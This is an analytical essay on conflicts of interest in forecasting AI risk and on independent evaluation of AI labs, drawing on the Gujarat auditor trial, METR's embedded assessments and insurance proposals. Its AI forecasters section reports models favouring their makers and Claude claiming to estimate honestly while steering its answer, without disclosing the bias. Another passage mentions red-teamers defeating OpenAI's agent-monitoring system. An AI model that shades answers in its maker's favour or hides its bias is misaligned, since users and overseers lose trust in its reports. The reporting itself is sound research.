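The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, split into a "concerned" group of experts on the subject and a sceptical group of mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

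The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Even important evidence can leave people far apart if it worries both of them. Suppose AI systems passed some test of dangerous abilities, and a concerned forecaster moved from 20% to 25% while a sceptic moved from 0.12% to 3%. The sceptic's estimate would have risen 25-fold, but the gap between the two would have grown from about 20 points to 22.

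The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which the economist Ezra Karger discussed in an interview about the project. The longer-term question covers a wider range of harms, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable. Still, the sceptics did not think AI was harmless. Much of the dispute seems to be about how soon AI could become so dangerous and whether people would have time to respond.

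The project mostly failed to bring the two groups together, if that was its aim, but it was more useful for ruling out explanations for their disagreement. The sceptics heard the concerned group's arguments at length and still disagreed, so their view was not simply due to being unaware of those arguments, an explanation Field's survey might suggest. Financial interest is also a poor explanation for the sceptics' low estimates, since most superforecasters do not work for AI companies. But the project involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so its results cannot show how most experts would respond to the same discussions.

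### Published models and dated revisions

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, publishes the model its forecasts are based on, along with dated revisions every few months that explain what changed. This makes it harder for its forecasters to forget how they reached a date, and a reader who doubts one assumption can see how much the forecast depends on it.

The revisions are most useful when forecasters state their expectations in advance. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance that the speed-up implied by METR's study of Anthropic would arrive so soon. Without that number, its members could have persuaded themselves that the result was roughly what they had expected. Because they had published it, they had to accept that either something in the model or METR's figures were probably wrong.

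A series of revisions can also reveal a bias before the event happens. A forecaster who uses evidence properly should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. Suppose she puts some risk at 10%, but thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to raise her estimate to 30% or leave it at 10%. Her estimate should already be 20%, the average of the two. If her revisions keep going the same way, she is probably reacting too slowly.

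Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo twice moved his forecast for an automated coder to an earlier date. Two moves would go in the same direction half the time by chance, and he had previously moved his dates later, so this is very weak evidence that he reacts slowly to new information. Testing for that would require many more revisions, preferably on many separate questions.

Steinhardt's improvement after his first round of forecasts gives some reason to think the practice works. But he was forecasting test scores, which he could check within a year or two. The AI Futures Project can correct its dates for automated coding in the same way, but events will give it far less opportunity to correct its views about whether AI would then harm people.

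### AI forecasters

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models answer differently when the question mentions the company that made them. This matters for forecasting because an AI system has no shares or salary, so it might seem a good replacement for a human forecaster with a financial stake.

In one experiment, a user said he was considering an investment in an AI company and asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI) and collected many answers to each version. The name should not affect the chance of an industry-wide crash, but Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini gave slightly higher probabilities when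 the company was Google.

One innocent explanation is that the models were judging whether the named company was a good investment. To rule this out, the researchers also showed the models a post that criticised language models and tagged one company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave more favourable answers when the post tagged Anthropic.

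The models rarely disclosed the bias to the user. In the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but seldom said that it had affected the estimate. Disclosing the conflict could even make a biased answer more persuasive, because the user may assume the model has already corrected for it.

Another experiment shows how this kind of bias can work. The researchers asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. They set the threshold at each model's usual answer, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. In its reasoning, Claude often wrote that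 it would estimate honestly, then adjusted the number of spots per giraffe until the total reached the good side. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Kunda described in people, though we don't know whether anything similar happens inside a model.

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank companies. They developed most of the tests on Claude, which probably made Claude look worse than its rivals. A model may also show no bias simply because it has no preference between the outcomes. Many of the effects were small, and the researchers did not test high-stakes decisions.

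A forecaster can ask a model the same question hundreds of times with different company names and measure how its answers change, which is hard to do with people. She can also remove the names. In one test, coding agents had to choose the best of four answers. The answers all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. Both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex favoured answers labelled with their own company's model on at least one set of questions. Telling the agents to load only the information needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

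Neither correction works well when the question is about a particular company. Different answers about how likely Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models are to be dangerous would not prove bias, because the risks may really differ. A forecaster could ask models from several companies, but those models may share biases learned from similar training data.

### Correcting twice, or in only one direction

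Each of these corrections can make an estimate worse if forecasters apply it to an error that has already been fixed. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* shows how to avoid this in a construction budget. A £100 million project starts with an uplift of 66%, or £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million on a measure that prevents a £30 million risk. They add £10 million to the cost and subtract £30 million from the uplift, for a total of £146 million. If they kept the full uplift, they would pay to prevent the risk and also set aside money in case it happened.

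Forecasters can easily correct for the same error more than once when they adjust estimates of AI risk. Suppose a company's safety claims have failed twice as often as it predicted. A critic doubles the company's 1% risk estimate because its staff own shares, doubles it again because worried people have left, and doubles it a third time because people underestimate fast growth, which brings it to 8%. But the company's record justifies only one doubling, and all three reasons may explain the same error. If so, the correct estimate is 2%. A reader who averages the critic's estimate with those of others who made the same adjustments won't notice the problem, because the estimates will agree.

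Correcting in only one direction is harder to notice because each step can be reasonable. A worried reader might discount Anthropic's reassurances because of its share price, allow for flaws in its safety argument, and accept a safety nonprofit's estimate of 80% without asking about its funding or reasoning. A sceptic can do the reverse. Ord and colleagues say that doubts about an argument should lower an extremely high estimate just as they raise an extremely low one.

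One safeguard is to choose the correction before seeing whose estimate it will change. A forecaster could write down that she will assume a 20% chance that any argument about AI catastrophe is seriously flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is. This rule raises an estimate of 0.1% to about 2% and lowers one of 80% to 66%. If she then changes the rule because she dislikes one of these results, she brings back the bias she was trying to remove.

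## Does it help to have someone else assess the risk?

An alternative to correcting an interested party's risk estimate is to ask someone with less to gain, but a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this is not enough by itself. Pollution auditors there had always been outsiders, but they reported what the factories wanted until a reform changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

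### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

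Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform together with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
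- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but re-checks found that only 56% were. The auditors also avoided making the factories look too clean. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

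About 29 readings in 100 falsely showed that a factory was obeying the law. The reform cut this to about 5 in 100. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

### What made the auditors honest

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, so the reform did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. This is a reason not to rely on the good character of AI evaluators.

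Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Re-checks alone are a weak deterrent if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business.

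The trial also had two advantages that no reform of auditing can supply. Engineers could find out the truth by taking another sample, and the regulator punished offenders. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Auditors can repeat a test of whether an AI model can break into a computer network, but they can't check an estimated 2% chance of catastrophe by measuring it again. An AI company also has less reason to change what it does if no authority will act on a bad report.

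### Who chooses and pays the assessors

METR, the nonprofit that has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, avoids the most obvious problem with the old Gujarat system because donors fund its work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to models and credits to run them.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria seem consistent with this. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per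 la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Anthropic says standards for funding are not yet settled.

The companies also choose their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat and issuers of mortgage securities did. Even an unpaid evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. METR has been fairly open about this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave the process at any time without the public finding out, and that METR had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

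The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need donations or the companies' money, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Its American counterpart got similar access that year through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntarily, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. A government that hopes to attract AI companies also has a reason not to offend them.

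### What the assessors can see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had offices and computers at the company, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

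Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What happens to the report |
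|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The factory | The factory | It goes to the factory and the regulator |
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central fund | It goes to the factory and the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR publishes it, with redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not announced | SecureBio needs approval to publish |

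METR's November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how these rights work in practice. Despite the redactions, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on evidence it had to leave out. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which helps only to the extent that METR is less biased.

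An outsider who sees the confidential material can at least compare it with what the company tells the public. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate of just under double and called a higher figure "plausible".

OpenAI's terms are stricter. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent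 at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Goodfire will publish findings too, but ITPro reports that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers.

The restrictions on interviews may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

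If one employee in ten knows about a problem, an evaluator who interviews 20 employees chosen at random has about an 88% chance of meeting at least one who knows (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to hide anything, because managers naturally recommend the people who know most about the official safety work, and those people may be the least likely to have noticed what it misses.

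Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI voluntarily picked credible partners, but says that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. Evaluators with less access than an employee can still produce useful results. METR's *Updates* describes how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Another METR employee did the same at Anthropic. These discoveries are the best evidence that outside assessment of AI companies helps, because the companies can confirm the weaknesses for themselves.

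Giving outside assessors more access does not help much if they lack the time to use it. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material to read in their six days at OpenAI that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Employees who have worked with the same systems for months will usually know more than outside assessors, so when they disagree, it does not always mean the employees are biased.

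### The assessors' own interests

Evaluators and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could push for safety more effectively from outside. Her experience helps her know what to look for, but a company might suspect her of holding a grudge. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report could lose him the job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which are meant to limit such moves.

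Cool-off periods also make it harder to find staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was already struggling to hire enough researchers, although it had plenty of money.

Like other safety nonprofits, METR depends on donors who are probably worried about AI, so it may gain by finding danger. When it sought donations in late 2025, it said each of its main programmes could use about $5 million the following year. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months.

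There is no good evidence that the need for donations has distorted METR's results. Its best-known experiment found that AI slowed programmers down, and an organisation trying to frighten its donors would probably not have wanted that result. But one such result does not rule out a bias in its judgements about risk, which are less constrained by data. Donors could adapt the Gujarat bonus by asking evaluators to predict test results or incidents and giving more money to the accurate ones. They could do this only for claims that can be checked within a year or so, not for estimates of extinction risk.

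### Audit laws and the White House accord

Laws can stop companies from withdrawing when they dislike an assessment. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. But Gujarat's old system already required yearly audits by officially certified auditors. Whether the American laws work better will depend on who assigns the auditors, where their fees come from and whether anyone repeats their work.

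Federal law could override state requirements for independent evaluations. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have barred states from imposing them, according to Wiblin. After the criticism, the company said it would let states set standards for evaluators.

The only federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leaders of several large AI companies signed in September 2026. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers object in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under such a system a company shares only what it wants to.

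The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier promise to give assessors the same access as an employee. An agreement to use some independent assessor is much easier to keep, so the accord may have given OpenAI a way to retreat from the stronger commitment.

### Putting a price on the risk

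Insurers lose their own money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to estimate it correctly that auditors usually lack. They can charge careless customers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make customers careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this effect moral hazard, and insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's precautions outweigh it.

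If a company is worth $10 billion and its AI has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, its expected loss is $100 million a year, because it can lose only what it owns. A safeguard that halves the risk would save it $50 million, so it won't buy one that costs $100 million. If the law made the company insure against the full damage, a fair premium would be $500 million. The safeguard would then cut the premium by $250 million, and the company would buy it.

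*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends compulsory insurance of roughly this kind, limited to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It warns that competing insurers may underprice risk to win customers, much as rating agencies and auditors became lenient to win theirs. It therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. If OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to the same mutual, for example, OpenAI would help pay for Anthropic's accidents and so would want someone to inspect Anthropic's safeguards. The paper would also forbid companies to rely on an insurer they own alone. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, though he says the company did not fund the research.

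The main objection is that nobody knows what to charge. Premiums would differ by a factor of about 170 depending on whether they were based on the median estimate of the concerned group or the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. A mutual might choose a low figure because all its owners would prefer one. Trout examines nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics as precedents for insurers pricing risks with little data, but none of them involved a technology that changes every few months.

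An insurer could not pay for the worst outcomes. An insurer with $200 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $200 billion or $20 trillion, so it has no more reason than the AI company to guard against damage above $200 billion. After extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance could still help indirectly if the failures that lead to smaller disasters, such as agents escaping from a test environment, are also steps towards larger ones. But a risk that arises only in the most capable systems, with no smaller accidents beforehand, would not affect the premium.

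### Helping insiders to speak

Evaluators and insurers can both miss problems that employees know about. Von Arx says interviews with staff help outside researchers find their blind spots. Wiblin argues that employees who object, resign or speak publicly have had a remarkable effect for the effort involved, partly because AI companies fear losing talented people who decide they work for the bad guys.

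Those employees need some protection because they usually have more to lose from any single disclosure than the public does. A 2025 California law bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It does not clearly protect someone who talks to a journalist or an organisation such as METR.

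It can also be hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, an internal memo quoted by KJZZ said that the company does "not terminate employees for raising concerns". The three researchers dispute this. A law against retaliation helps only if a court or regulator can see enough evidence to decide whose account is right. The researchers asked for clear rules on working with outsiders, which would make such disputes easier to settle.

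Whistleblowers choose to come forward, so their risk estimates are unrepresentative, but their factual claims can still be useful. If an employee says that managers ignored an alarm on a particular day, an evaluator with access to the company's records can check whether there was an alarm and what the managers did next.
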